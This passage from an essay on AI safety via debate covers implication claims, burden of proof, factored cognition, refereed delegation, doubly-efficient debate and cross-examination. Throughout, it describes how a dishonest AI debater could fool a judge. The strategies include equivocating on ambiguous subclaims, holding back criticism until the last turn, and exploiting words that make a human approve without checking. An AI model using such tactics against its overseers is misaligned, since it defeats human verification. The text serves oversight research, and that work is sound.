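A defender can also use the associated conditional to get around the derivability reading. Suppose that in Barnes and Christiano's example, *A* has no bearing on *F*. If *A* is the only subclaim, the challenger can dispute the inference without knowing whether *A* is true, because nobody could derive *F* from it. But if the defender adds the subclaim "if *A*, then *F*", *F* follows by modus ponens. The doubtful step is now a premise, which counts as true whenever *A* is false, so a challenger who doesn't know whether *A* is true must again guess which claim to dispute.

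#### Who gets to supply the premise

A missing premise can usually be supplied in more than one way, and the choice can decide the dispute. Govier's example is Garrett Hardin's 1970 argument in *Science* that because it would be tolerable to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, it would be tolerable to do so after however many children population control requires. The missing premise could be the associated conditional, that if the first is tolerable, so is the second. It could also be that any operation permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one, or that the same holds for anything, not only operations. The broader premises are much easier to attack, but Hardin may never have believed them.

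A dishonest challenger could exploit this. In response to the argument that skips 12, it might say the defender must be assuming that numbers between two ranges are never prime. That premise is false, and refuting it would make a harmless omission look like a serious mistake. The defender should therefore supply the missing premise, and the challenger should attack only what the defender has accepted.

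Scholars who reconstruct written arguments can't always ask the author what was meant, so they disagree about how to guess. Many philosophers favour charity, which means choosing premises that make the argument as good as possible. Govier thinks readers can take this too far and end up with a better argument than the one the author wrote. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, also play down charity and put more weight on parsimony. In a debate, the challenger can ask the defender, which makes the problem much smaller.

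The debaters still need to agree on what belongs in the background rules. Govier criticises the logician Irving Copi for treating this argument as incomplete: Al is older than Bill, Bill is older than Charlie, so Al is older than Charlie. Copi wanted a further premise that "older than" is transitive. Govier replies that the premises already make the conclusion certain, and that a reader who demands this premise could go on to demand another, that "Al" refers to the same person throughout. This seems right for ages, where any judge will see that the conclusion follows. But her standard is too lenient for arithmetic. It is just as certain that 12 is not prime, so by her standard the argument that skips 12 would also be complete.

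### What the challenger concedes

A challenger that disputes the inference claims that the parent wouldn't follow even if all the subclaims were true. It doesn't have to agree that they are true. An honest challenger can therefore say that 4 and 6 don't make 9 without accepting the false subclaim that there are 6 primes from 11 to 20.

Some rules blur this difference. Barnes and colleagues, for instance, let the judge treat anything both debaters agree on as true, since one of them is supposed to be honest. If a judge took silence for agreement, "6 from 11 to 20" would count as true as soon as the challenger disputed the addition instead.

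Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their own rule for concessions was wrong. Under that rule, when a debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that each objection would probably have succeeded and that no other obvious ones exist. But a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, and the honest debater gains by contesting it only if contesting offers better odds than conceding. A concession may therefore reflect what a debater thinks of its chances more than what it believes.

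The concession should bind the challenger for the rest of that line of argument. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 blog post, proposes a general rule of this sort for tree-structured debates. Under it, each new argument must contest the statement currently under discussion, and a debater may not challenge that statement indirectly by attacking something higher up. A challenger who chose the inference could then not go back to disputing the subclaims if the challenge was failing.

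The defender must also be held to its subclaims. Suppose the challenger disputes the step from 4 and 6 to 9, and the material reading applies. The defender can then point out that there are 4 primes from 11 to 20, not 6. Because one of its subclaims is false, the implication claim is true, and the defender wins the debate by refuting its own subclaim. If a rule makes both debaters take 4 and 6 as given, they can argue only about whether 4 and 6 make 9.

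Barnes and Christiano have a similar rule for probabilities. When one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the earlier answers of the debater who asked were right. Their example is an honest debater who is confident that *A* and *B* aren't both true but doesn't know which is false. It can give *A* a probability of 50% and then, assuming *A*, give *B* a probability of zero. Assuming *A* to answer the second question doesn't commit the debater to *A* being true.

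A concession shouldn't carry over into other debates. A challenger who conceded "5 primes from 1 to 11" to focus on the overlap hasn't shown that the count is right, so a new challenger should be free to dispute it. Anyone who reads the transcript later also shouldn't treat the undisputed subclaims as established by the debate.

### Who has to prove what

When the implication claim is on the defender's list, the defender bears the burden of proof. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the burden falls on the debater who raises a structural objection.

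On the material reading, this second arrangement is very hard on the challenger. To prove the implication claim false, the challenger has to show that every subclaim is true and that the parent is false. But the debaters already disagreed about whether the parent is false, and recursion was meant to keep the judge from having to settle that. On the derivability reading, the challenger only has to show that something is missing. It can say that neither range includes 12 and leave the defender to explain why that doesn't matter.

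*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends rules from American policy debate, where the affirmative team has to prove its proposition and in return speaks last, and nobody may introduce a new argument in the final four speeches. The post recommends these rules because AI critics in some recent experiments learned to save their best criticism for the last turn. Doing this would be especially unfair when the criticism is about a missing premise, because a challenger who waits until the end to mention the number 12 can win against an argument that the defender could have completed in four words.

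The commenter, a former debater who now works on AI debate, doubts that much else from human debate will transfer. Human debaters lay out their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas recursive debate is meant for arguments too large to write out. The defender can't be expected to fill every gap in advance, so it needs a chance to respond when the challenger finds one.

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the challenger must give every subclaim a probability instead of choosing a target. The defender then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The challenger never has to say where the fault is, but the defender's job gets harder, since the challenger can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts.

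### The case for each reading

The material reading protects honest defenders, because a challenger can't beat a true claim supported by true subclaims by complaining that the argument skipped a step. This protection matters because complete arguments are long. When Govier tries to fill out two short inferences by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield about whether common sense in Voltaire's day was the same as ours, she adds five premises and suspects that even these aren't enough. A defender who had to do the same in 250 characters would run out of room.

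The weakness of the material reading is that an implication claim can be true even when the premises don't support the conclusion. "2 is prime, and 3 is prime, so there are 8 primes up to 20" passes, but it doesn't show the judge why there are 8. To rule on the implication claim, the judge may need to know whether the parent claim is true, and in that case the debate hasn't made the question any smaller.

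Under the derivability reading, the judge can rule on the step alone, as in the functor example from 2018, and the challenger needs less knowledge. But true claims can lose, and the ruling depends on which background rules the debaters have agreed on.

Li and colleagues' standard falls between the material reading and derivability. Their requirement that right subanswers lead to the right parent answer resembles the material reading. By itself, it would let the rule AND accept "4 primes up to 10" and "6 primes from 11 to 20" as a decomposition of "9 primes up to 20", because one subclaim is false and AND correctly returns "false" for the parent. But they also want this to be easy to verify, which brings the standard much closer to derivability. Nobody could verify it here without counting the primes first, so a cautious rule would reject the decomposition.

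For debates in ordinary language, the best choice is probably to keep the burden of proof on the defender, hold it to its own subclaims, and let it add a missing premise when the challenger points to a gap. The two readings then give the same results for all five arguments about primes. The defender who skipped 12 says that 12 isn't prime and wins. The defender who claimed that 4 and 6 make 9 can't deny the 6 and has nothing true to add, so it loses. A defender could still respond to every challenge with another associated conditional, but it would use up its rounds without making anything simpler, and it loses if the judge can't verify the last conditional.

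## How an inference dispute ends

A judge who rules on an inference decides whether the parent claim would follow if its subclaims were true. The judge doesn't have to know whether the subclaims are true.

Suppose the defender says that there are 168 primes up to 1,000 and 135 from 1,001 to 2,000, so there are 303 up to 2,000. Few judges know either count, but anyone can see that the two ranges cover every number up to 2,000 without overlapping, and that 168 and 135 add up to 303. If the challenger has disputed the inference, the judge can rule for the defender without checking either count.

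Now suppose the defender says 170 instead of 168, and 305 instead of 303. Both figures are wrong, but the inference is as good as before, so the judge should still rule for the defender. The defender then wins the debate with a false claim, because the challenger disputed the wrong part of the argument. A judge who knows the right total may want to rule for the challenger anyway. Ruling that way would reward challengers for objecting to whatever the judge already doubts, whether or not they had found the fault.

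To rule on the inference, the judge only has to understand what the defender said and reason from it, whereas ruling on a premise such as "there are 168 primes up to 1,000" means counting them or looking the number up. An inference dispute is therefore easier for a judge who knows little about the subject, provided the terms are clear enough to reason with. But if the judge is only 80% sure that the conclusion follows, they haven't verified the inference, and the challenger wins.

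### Weak factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces small enough to think through separately. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described two versions of it in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a blog post about which assumptions debate needs. In the strong version, a person can answer any question either directly or by breaking it into subquestions and combining the answers. In the weak version, the person doesn't have to find the breakdown. For every question with a correct answer, there only has to be some tree of decompositions that meets these conditions:

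- At every leaf, a human can verify that the answer is correct.
- Everywhere else in the tree, a human can verify the answer on the assumption that the subanswers are correct.
- The human "never verifies an incorrect answer given correct subanswers".

According to Shah, debate needs only the weak version because the debaters have to find the tree. They must therefore be capable enough to find it.

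Shah put the last condition in brackets, but debate would be useless without it, because it excludes invalid decompositions. A judge who approves every argument will approve all the leaves and inferences in a good tree, so an honest defender always wins. But the defender who counts the prime 11 twice also wins. That defender's subanswers are correct and the conclusion isn't, so this judge violates only the last condition. A judge who rejects everything would satisfy that condition, but no honest defender could win.

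Given the last condition, the earlier proof about implication claims also applies here, so a wrong answer always has beneath it a wrong subanswer or an inference the judge would reject. Because the tree is finite, following the wrong subanswers down leads either to such an inference or to a wrong leaf. A leaf has no subanswers, so for leaves the condition means that the judge never approves a wrong leaf.

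Requiring that the judge never approve a bad inference is demanding, but it isn't enough for such mistakes to be rare, because the defender chooses the decomposition. If a judge approves one bad inference in a thousand and the defender can predict which one, the defender will use it. In a deliberately absurd example from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an AI system proposes routes for a travelling salesman, and whenever it uses a word like "democratic" or "peaceful", the human approves the route without checking the distance. This human could be an excellent judge of routes on average and still approve anything a dishonest system wanted.

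The post assumes that people can correct such mistakes once someone explains them well enough. If so, it may be better for the debaters to argue about a disputed inference before the judge rules on it.

### Ruling at once or arguing further

Suppose the defender claims that a tenant gave proper notice of leaving a flat. The defender offers two subclaims: the lease requires written notice 60 days before leaving, and the tenant sent an email on 1 March saying they would leave on 30 April. The challenger disputes the inference.

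If the judge has to rule immediately, they need to work out the number of days and decide whether an email counts as written notice. They may not know, in which case an honest defender loses. Or they may check the dates, forget about the email and approve an inference that doesn't hold.

If the rules allow further argument, the defender has to support the implication claim. The defender might say that 30 April is 60 days after 1 March, that the lease counts email as writing, and that these statements together establish the disputed inference. The last statement is a new implication claim. If the challenger now disputes the statement about email, the dispute is about what the lease says rather than whether a conclusion follows, and the judge can settle it by reading the lease.

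The challenger could instead dispute the new implication claim by arguing that the lease requires notice to the landlord, but the email went to the letting agent. The defender would then lose unless it could find a clause that lets the agent receive notices.

Each of these rounds adds premises to the same argument. If the original subclaims are *C*, the parent claim is *P* and the new subclaims are *D*, then the new implication claim is "if *D*, then if *C*, then *P*". Read as a material conditional, this is equivalent to "if *C* and *D*, then *P*". The judge still has to decide whether the notice was proper, but has more information to reason from.

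Further argument gives an honest debater a chance to point out what the judge would have missed, but it uses up rounds. If the rules allow three more levels, the defender has to make the inference simple enough for the judge within those three. An immediate ruling is better when the judge can already see whether the conclusion follows.

### What has to become smaller

We can describe this progress with a difficulty function, which assigns each statement *s* a positive number *d(s)* measuring how hard *s* is for a particular judge to verify. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set it so that the judge can verify exactly the statements with a difficulty of 1 or less.

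These statements form level 0. Level 1 adds every statement that the defender can support using only statements from level 0, where the implication claim must also be on level 0. Level 2 adds what the defender can support using levels 0 and 1, and so on. If both debaters are as capable as possible, an honest defender can win with a true claim exactly when the claim is on one of these levels.

The same condition can be written as a formula. The defender picks a tree *T* of possible arguments, and the challenger picks the path through it that ends in the hardest statement *s*. The honest defender can win when

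min over *T* of (max over *s* of *d(s)*) ≤ 1.

For the debate to end well for the defender, every statement on the defender's list must be on a lower level than the parent claim. Difficulty doesn't have to fall in every round. A subclaim may be harder to verify directly than its parent and still be useful if it breaks up easily into simple parts. Length is an even worse guide to a statement's level than difficulty is.

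The implication claim has to be on a lower level too. Suppose a disputed inference has a difficulty of 5, and the defender supports it with two subclaims of difficulty 0.5 and a new implication claim of difficulty 5. If the defender does this in every round, the subclaims will be easy, but the implication claim will stay at 5 and the judge will never be able to verify it.

Implication claims can be especially hard to read because they refer to everything else on the list. To verify "Statements 1 to 6 together imply the answer", the judge must understand all six statements, the answer, and any terms from earlier rounds. To verify statement 4, the judge may need only that statement and a definition. Repeated inference disputes make this worse. If an argument has four subclaims and the challenger disputes the inference three times, with four new subclaims each time, the judge could end up with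 sixteen premises.

A defender can reduce the burden by drawing intermediate conclusions, so that each inference uses only two or three statements. But this makes the tree deeper, and a fixed number of rounds may be too few.

The conditional question also saves the judge some work. In a long mathematical proof, the defender may claim that a function with certain properties exists. Constructing that function might take several pages. If the challenger accepts that it exists and disputes what the defender concludes from it, the judge assumes the function exists and doesn't have to read the construction.

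### What the tortoise said

Further argument works only if the judge eventually draws a conclusion. Lewis Carroll's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise, from "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), shows what happens otherwise. The argument they discuss comes from geometry:

- *A*: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- *B*: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
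- *Z*: Therefore, the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts every premise Achilles adds, but never accepts *Z*. Achilles first adds *C*, the premise that if *A* and *B* are true, *Z* must be true. He then adds *D*, the premise that if *A*, *B* and *C* are true, *Z* must be true.

The additions soon stop contributing anything. *C* at least connects *A* and *B* to *Z*. But *D* would be true whatever *A*, *B* and *Z* were about, because *C* already states that *Z* is true if *A* and *B* are. Adding *D* therefore won't help anyone who can't infer *Z* from *A*, *B* and *C*.

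The philosopher Peter Winch concluded in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that learning to infer means learning to do something, as well as learning how statements are related. Judging a debate also requires this ability. Writing the implication claim on the list gives the challenger something to dispute, but to verify it the judge still has to suppose that the subclaims are true and see whether the parent claim follows. A judge who could only read statements and agree with them would never reach the parent claim by inference, however many statements were added to the list.

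Arguing about an inference can still be useful despite the regress. When the defender of the tenant's notice added that the lease counts email as writing, the judge learned something that made the next inference easier. Carroll's dialogue also gives no reason to doubt the argument about the triangle, since the tortoise never says what is missing from it. A judge who is willing to draw conclusions isn't necessarily reliable, because the judge can still draw the wrong ones.

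### A challenger who always objects

A challenger could copy Lewis Carroll's tortoise by answering every argument with "that does not follow". If each list includes an implication claim, the rules allow this reply in every round, and the challenger never has to give a reason.

An honest defender beats this strategy by moving down a level each time the challenger objects and supporting the inference with simpler statements, until it reaches an implication claim that the judge can verify. In the idealised protocol with listed implications, the defender may stop the debate there. With the triangle, it could stop at *C*, so nobody would have to write down *D*. The judge would see that *C* is true, and the challenger would lose.

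A challenger who always disputes the inference also gives up the chance to win on a false premise. A dishonest defender could beat this challenger every time by using valid inferences and putting the falsehood in a subclaim, so training should discourage constant objections to the inference. The exception would be a judge who can't perform even simple inferences, because the challenger could then win every debate by saying "that does not follow", even when the defender is right.

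This problem is worse in debates that don't force the debaters to narrow the dispute, because a debater who has lost the argument can keep replying in the hope of having the last word. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule to prevent this. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new reply seems to defeat the previous argument. If it does, the debater who replied gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.

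The larger penalty matters because the debate may stop at any time. Let *p* be the probability that it stops right after a dishonest but convincing reply, and suppose the opponent will otherwise refute it. If the penalty were 1 point, the reply would be worth 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, which is always a gain. With a penalty of 2 points, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half, so a beaten debater would then do better to concede.

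Shah pointed out that the rule can also make an honest debater concede. Suppose the first debater lies and the second could refute the lie, but expects the first to give a dishonest and convincing answer with probability *q*. The refutation is worth 1 − 2*q* points on average, so the honest debater should concede if *q* is more than one half. The post's author agreed in the discussion that this was a serious problem.

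Shah preferred the ordinary rule, under which one debater wins and the other loses, but acknowledged that it needs an extra assumption to make arguments end. If the honest side reaches a point that has no convincing reply before the debate runs out of turns, it gets the last word and wins. In recursive debate, the falling levels make arguments end, but only if the defender can find subclaims and inferences that really are easier to judge.

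### Halving a computation

Some disputes end with an inference that a machine can check. Suppose two companies run the same program on the same input for 1,024 steps and report different outputs. The machine's state at each step is everything in its memory and registers. The companies agree about the state at step 0, which contains only the program and its input, but disagree about the state at step 1,024.

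A referee asks both debaters for the state at step 512. Their disagreement must arise after that step if their answers match, and at or before it if they differ. Either way, the remaining interval is half as long, and it starts at a state they agree on and ends at one they dispute. After 10 halvings, the interval is a single step.

Suppose one company makes a mistake between steps 422 and 423, and its states are wrong from then on. The companies disagree about state 512, agree about 256 and 384, disagree about 448, agree about 416, disagree about 432 and 424, agree about 420 and 422, and disagree about 423. The referee starts a machine in the agreed state 422, runs one instruction and compares the result with the two versions of state 423. At least one company must be wrong, and the referee can find out which without knowing what the program is for.

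In this last dispute, the debaters agree on the starting state, so they can only dispute the inference from it to the next state. The starting state provides the premises, the machine's rules are the rules of inference, and the next state is the conclusion.

Halving always reaches this point because it can turn a disputed premise into a disputed conclusion. When the companies disagree about state 512, the referee can't use it as the starting point for the second half. So the referee turns to the first half, which starts from a state both companies accept and has state 512 as its conclusion. There is always an earlier agreed state to go back to because the companies started from the same input.

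Ordinary arguments don't guarantee this. If the tenant and the landlord disagree about whether the email was sent, they can cite other evidence, but they may disagree about that too. Eventually the judge may have to rule on a fact rather than an inference.

### Referees with very little computing power

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), developed this approach for a client who wants to use untrusted servers but doesn't have the resources to repeat their work. The client gives the task to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, so doubling the number of steps adds about one round. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

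*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the general idea of a weak verifier and competing provers, one of whom is honest, to work by Uriel Feige and others in 1988 and 1997. It adds that refereed delegation is simpler and much more efficient than protocols for checking a single untrusted server.

In each round, each server sends a hash of its memory instead of the whole memory. The hash is a short fingerprint that the referee can compare with the other server's. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so matching hashes mean matching states. The hashes also commit the servers to their earlier answers, so a server can't change its account of step 512 after seeing where the dispute is going.

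Optimistic rollups such as Arbitrum use the same idea. A rollup processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and reports the results to it. Others have a limited time to challenge a result. The blockchain acts as the referee, but computing on it is expensive. As *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, the simplest kind of challenge would require the blockchain to perform the whole computation.

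The method that needs less computation starts with a claimed hash of the final state. The parties then repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until they have narrowed their disagreement to one step. The blockchain executes that step, which is often called a one-step proof. *Dave* (2024), which describes a newer protocol of this type, credits the basic method to Canetti and his co-authors.

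The dispute has to continue until what remains is small enough for the referee to check at once. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with 4,096 transaction requests stored in a hash tree with 12 levels. Proving that a particular request is in the tree means checking a path through all 12 levels. A game that narrows the dispute to part of this path takes 4 moves per player. If the blockchain can check the entire path at once, one move is enough. The same applies to the leaves of a debate between AI systems, where a more capable judge can rule on larger steps, so the debate needs fewer rounds.

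Disputes about neural networks show why it matters that the last step has a single correct result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running AI models. The referee finds the training step at which two providers diverge, then the first operation within that step on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee performs only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

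But two honest providers can get different results if they use different hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips often add numbers in different orders. A referee would accuse an honest provider of cheating. Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn AI, wrote software that fixes the order of these operations. Running or training a model with about a billion parameters took around 60% longer as a result. Even with this slowdown, they estimate that the whole scheme requires less than ten times the work of running the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

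Human judges have no equivalent of this software. Two careful people can disagree about whether a conclusion follows, and the result of the debate may then depend on who is judging.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) combined halving with human judgment. The 2018 proof had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the 2023 protocols, an honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than solving the problem directly would take, even if its opponent has no such limit. The judge does much less work than either debater.

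The task is modeled as a program that can ask a human questions. Most of its steps are mechanical, but some use a human's answer. The debaters have to predict what the human would say, and the protocol consults a real person only about the step in dispute.

In the simpler protocol, the defender claims that the program outputs 1 and gives the machine's state (the contents of its memory) halfway through the run. The challenger says which half is wrong. The defender then gives the middle state of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left. The judge checks that the states make sense and that the last two are one correct step apart. If the program runs for *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the judge's work grows in proportion to *S* × log *T*, and the number of questions to a human stays constant.

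Unlike in the earlier example with the companies, only the defender gives states here, and the challenger points to a half. If the final output is false, at least one half contains an error, and an honest challenger can find it by running the program from the states the defender gave. The second half can contain an error even if the middle state is wrong.

In a second protocol, the judge doesn't need to examine complete states. The defender writes out a transcript of the entire run, and the challenger points to one entry. The judge reads only the earlier entries that the machine would use to calculate it, then checks whether the disputed entry is correct given those. The judge doesn't check whether the earlier entries are correct. This is the conditional question described at the beginning, and here the program's instructions determine what follows from the earlier entries.

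If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry in the transcript must be incorrect given the entries it depends on. Otherwise the whole transcript would be correct, because everyone agrees on the input. An honest challenger can find such an entry by running the program and looking for the first entry that differs from its own result. Every earlier entry is correct, so the defender must have calculated this one incorrectly. The protocol relies on cross-examination to prevent the defender from adjusting the transcript to suit the question.

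One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the AI system to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. If the defender excludes a study and the challenger objects, human raters consider whether that study is flawed instead of checking the whole review.

People won't always agree about whether there is a clear flaw, so another version of the protocol lets the defender state a probability. If the defender says a rater has a 75% chance of finding a clear flaw, it wins the dispute when the share of raters who find one is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task, so the number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly errors in individual judgments can affect the final result. If *K* doesn't grow with the length of the task, neither does the number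 of judgments.

These guarantees depend on humans answering correctly, at least on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list bias as an open problem, since debaters might exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. The defender also has to be able to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check in full, given enough time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether it is realistic to assume that two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They show that a verifier can check a single AI system by testing a sample of the human judgments it relied on, provided the final result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments changed. If the result would stay the same with 1% of them changed, for instance, the version of their method that uses the fewest checks needs on the order of 100, however many judgments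 there were.

No such method can work for every task, because some results depend on every judgment being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas in laws and contracts that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A random sample of a long contract would probably miss such a comma. An opponent that has read the whole contract can point to it, and the judge then only has to decide how the comma changes the meaning of one sentence.

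## Ambiguous subclaims that survive either challenge

The proof about implication claims assumes that each statement keeps the same meaning throughout the debate. When the debate is in ordinary language, the defender may be able to decide what a subclaim means after seeing whether the challenger disputes the inference or a premise. It can then defend a false conclusion against either challenge.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI, particularly once they had made their debates recursive. They describe it with an argument in two steps:

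1. *X* is true.
2. *X* implies *Y*.

The defender argues for the conclusion *Y* from the subclaim *X*, but *X* has two reasonable meanings. *X₁* is true but doesn't imply *Y*, while *X₂* implies *Y* but is false. If the challenger disputes the subclaim, the defender says it meant *X₁*, and if the challenger disputes the inference, the defender says it meant *X₂*. The defender wins either way, although neither meaning makes both the subclaim true and the inference valid.

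This is equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses within the same argument. Barnes and colleagues compare it to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a more modest one. Recursion makes equivocation easier because each round covers only one part of the argument. As Barnes explained to Filan, a judge who sees the expression in one context can easily accept the reading that fits there without noticing that it conflicts with the reading the defender needs elsewhere.

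### Primes and icebergs

In the prime-counting debate, the subclaim that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous in this way. Suppose the dishonest debater also claims that there are 3 primes up to 5, for a total of 5 up to 10. If "between" excludes 5, the ambiguous subclaim is false. If it includes 5, the subclaim is true, but the total counts the prime 5 twice.

The second example comes from the physics debates. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

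Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres (the weight of the air is negligible). At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are below the waterline. Then the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice now displaces 90 litres instead of 70, but the ice and air together displaced 90 litres from the start, so the water level stays the same.

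| | Primes | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| *X*, the ambiguous subclaim | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | The iceberg's displacement increases |
| *Y*, the false conclusion | There are 5 primes up to 10 | The water spills over |
| *X₁*, true but no support for *Y* | "Between" includes 5 | "Displacement" covers only the ice |
| *X₂*, false but enough for *Y* | "Between" leaves out 5 | "Displacement" covers the ice and the air |

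Barnes and colleagues point out that "displacement" could also refer to the air the iceberg pushes aside, and that "weight" could mean either mass times gravity or the force pressing downwards. Those two differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. Any of these distinctions could decide whether a statement in the debate is true.

### Asking and explaining

When there are only two possible meanings, the challenger can ask which one the defender intends before choosing a target. In the iceberg debate, the challenger could also wait until the defender has chosen a meaning, then explain that the defender first used "displacement" for the total, since otherwise the water wouldn't spill over, but is now defending a claim about the ice alone. The explanation Barnes and colleagues suggest takes about 220 characters, most of the 250-character limit. They found that such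 explanations sometimes worked but weren't reliable, and they expected less familiar concepts to cause more trouble than volume and displacement.

The judge can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably do so too. Requiring the defender to spell out everything in advance doesn't work either. Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters list every claim they might need and then letting them use only those claims. But a debate can go in so many directions that nobody could write such a list, especially with an opponent looking for questions it doesn't cover.

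She mentioned the problem to Paul Christiano, who discussed it with Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate.

### Cross-examination

The resulting rule, called cross-examination, is that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately after writing it. This is practical with AI debaters because one can save a copy of the debater at that moment and question the copy later.

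With the iceberg, cross-examination works like this:

1. The defender writes its argument, and the program running the debate saves a copy of the defender.
2. Before choosing a target, the challenger asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air, or only the ice.
3. The copy answers without knowing whether the challenger will dispute the subclaim or the inference, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.
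4. If the answer is "only the ice", the challenger disputes the inference, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean that the iceberg displaces more water in total. If the answer is "the ice and the air", the challenger disputes the subclaim, because that total doesn't increase.
5. If the defender later uses the other meaning, the challenger shows the judge the copy's answer.

The honest debater chose its target the same way in the prime-counting debate. The answer about "between" left out 5, so the debater disputed the subclaim rather than the structure of the argument.

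Under the 2020 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. They can ask about any earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer, and the question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater chooses to show. A debater may ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and show whichever answer is most useful.

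Repeating the question exposes a defender that answers at random. Let *r* be the probability that a copy's answer contradicts the meaning the defender is now using. The probability of at least one such answer in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which is 97% if *r* is 30%.

But the same rule can hurt an honest defender. If its copies misunderstand the question only 1% of the time, ten attempts still produce a contradiction in almost 10% of cases. Since the judge is looking for evidence of lying, one slip could lose the debate. Showing the judge all ten answers would show that nine or so agree, but the judge would have as many as 2,000 more characters to read.

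It doesn't help a defender to say that "displacement" means one thing in the subclaim and another in the inference, because the implication claim has to be about the subclaim the defender actually offered. If that subclaim is about the ice alone, the challenger can dispute the step from there to the water spilling over. Barnes and colleagues let debaters number pieces of text and refer to them by number, which makes it easier to show that both steps rely on the same statement.

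Cross-examination is simple to implement with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of a model or, using less compute, removing the earlier messages of the debate from the model's input before asking the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the rule similarly, allowing a debater to erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the debate.

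### Substitutes for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised two alternatives for debates between humans. The first is good-faith backtracking. If an answer surprises the debater who asked for it, both debaters return to the round where the disputed text appeared. Its writer confirms what it means, and they replay the debate from there, so the opponent can choose a different target. If a debate ends without backtracking, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to those answers in advance.

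A debater who expects to lose could backtrack forever, so this version depends on people playing in good faith. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable for experiments meant to imitate a mechanism that would constrain AI systems even if those systems didn't act in good faith.

The second substitute uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. If the challenger suspects the defender has adjusted an answer to suit the debate, the defender's partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed text, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the defender's partner. If the guess is right, the challenger's team wins.

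Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team version, and readers soon found faults in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should demand this test immediately, even if the defender has done nothing wrong. Another reader proposed asking a yes-or-no question and letting the challenger win if the defender and the partner disagree. But the challenger could then choose a question so obscure that two honest people would answer it differently. The defender's team could also agree to answer "yes" to every question, though randomly reversing the wording of some questions might prevent that.

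### Concepts too large to describe

One question is enough to settle what "between" means, but some concepts need more detail than the judge could ever read. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a machine that runs for 2 to the power *n* steps and whose state is too large to write out in the debate. The dishonest defender gives short descriptions of the state at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the judge could read complete states, the challenger could find the error by bisection, repeatedly choosing the half that contains it.

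Each short description fits a huge number of states. Suppose a state consists of 10,000 bits and a description has 250 characters of seven bits each, or 1,750 bits. On average, a description fits at least 2^8250 states.

The challenger can still handle the first round. According to Barnes and colleagues, exactly one halfway state follows from the true start, and exactly one leads to the claimed end. Since the claimed end is false, these states differ in at least one bit. The challenger asks for that bit and picks the half that the answer makes false. After another round or two, however, the states at both ends of the disputed interval may also be vague. A huge number of middle states then fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number fit some reading of the end, even if no state fits both. The challenger can't find out which half contains the error by asking any reasonable number of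 questions within the debate.

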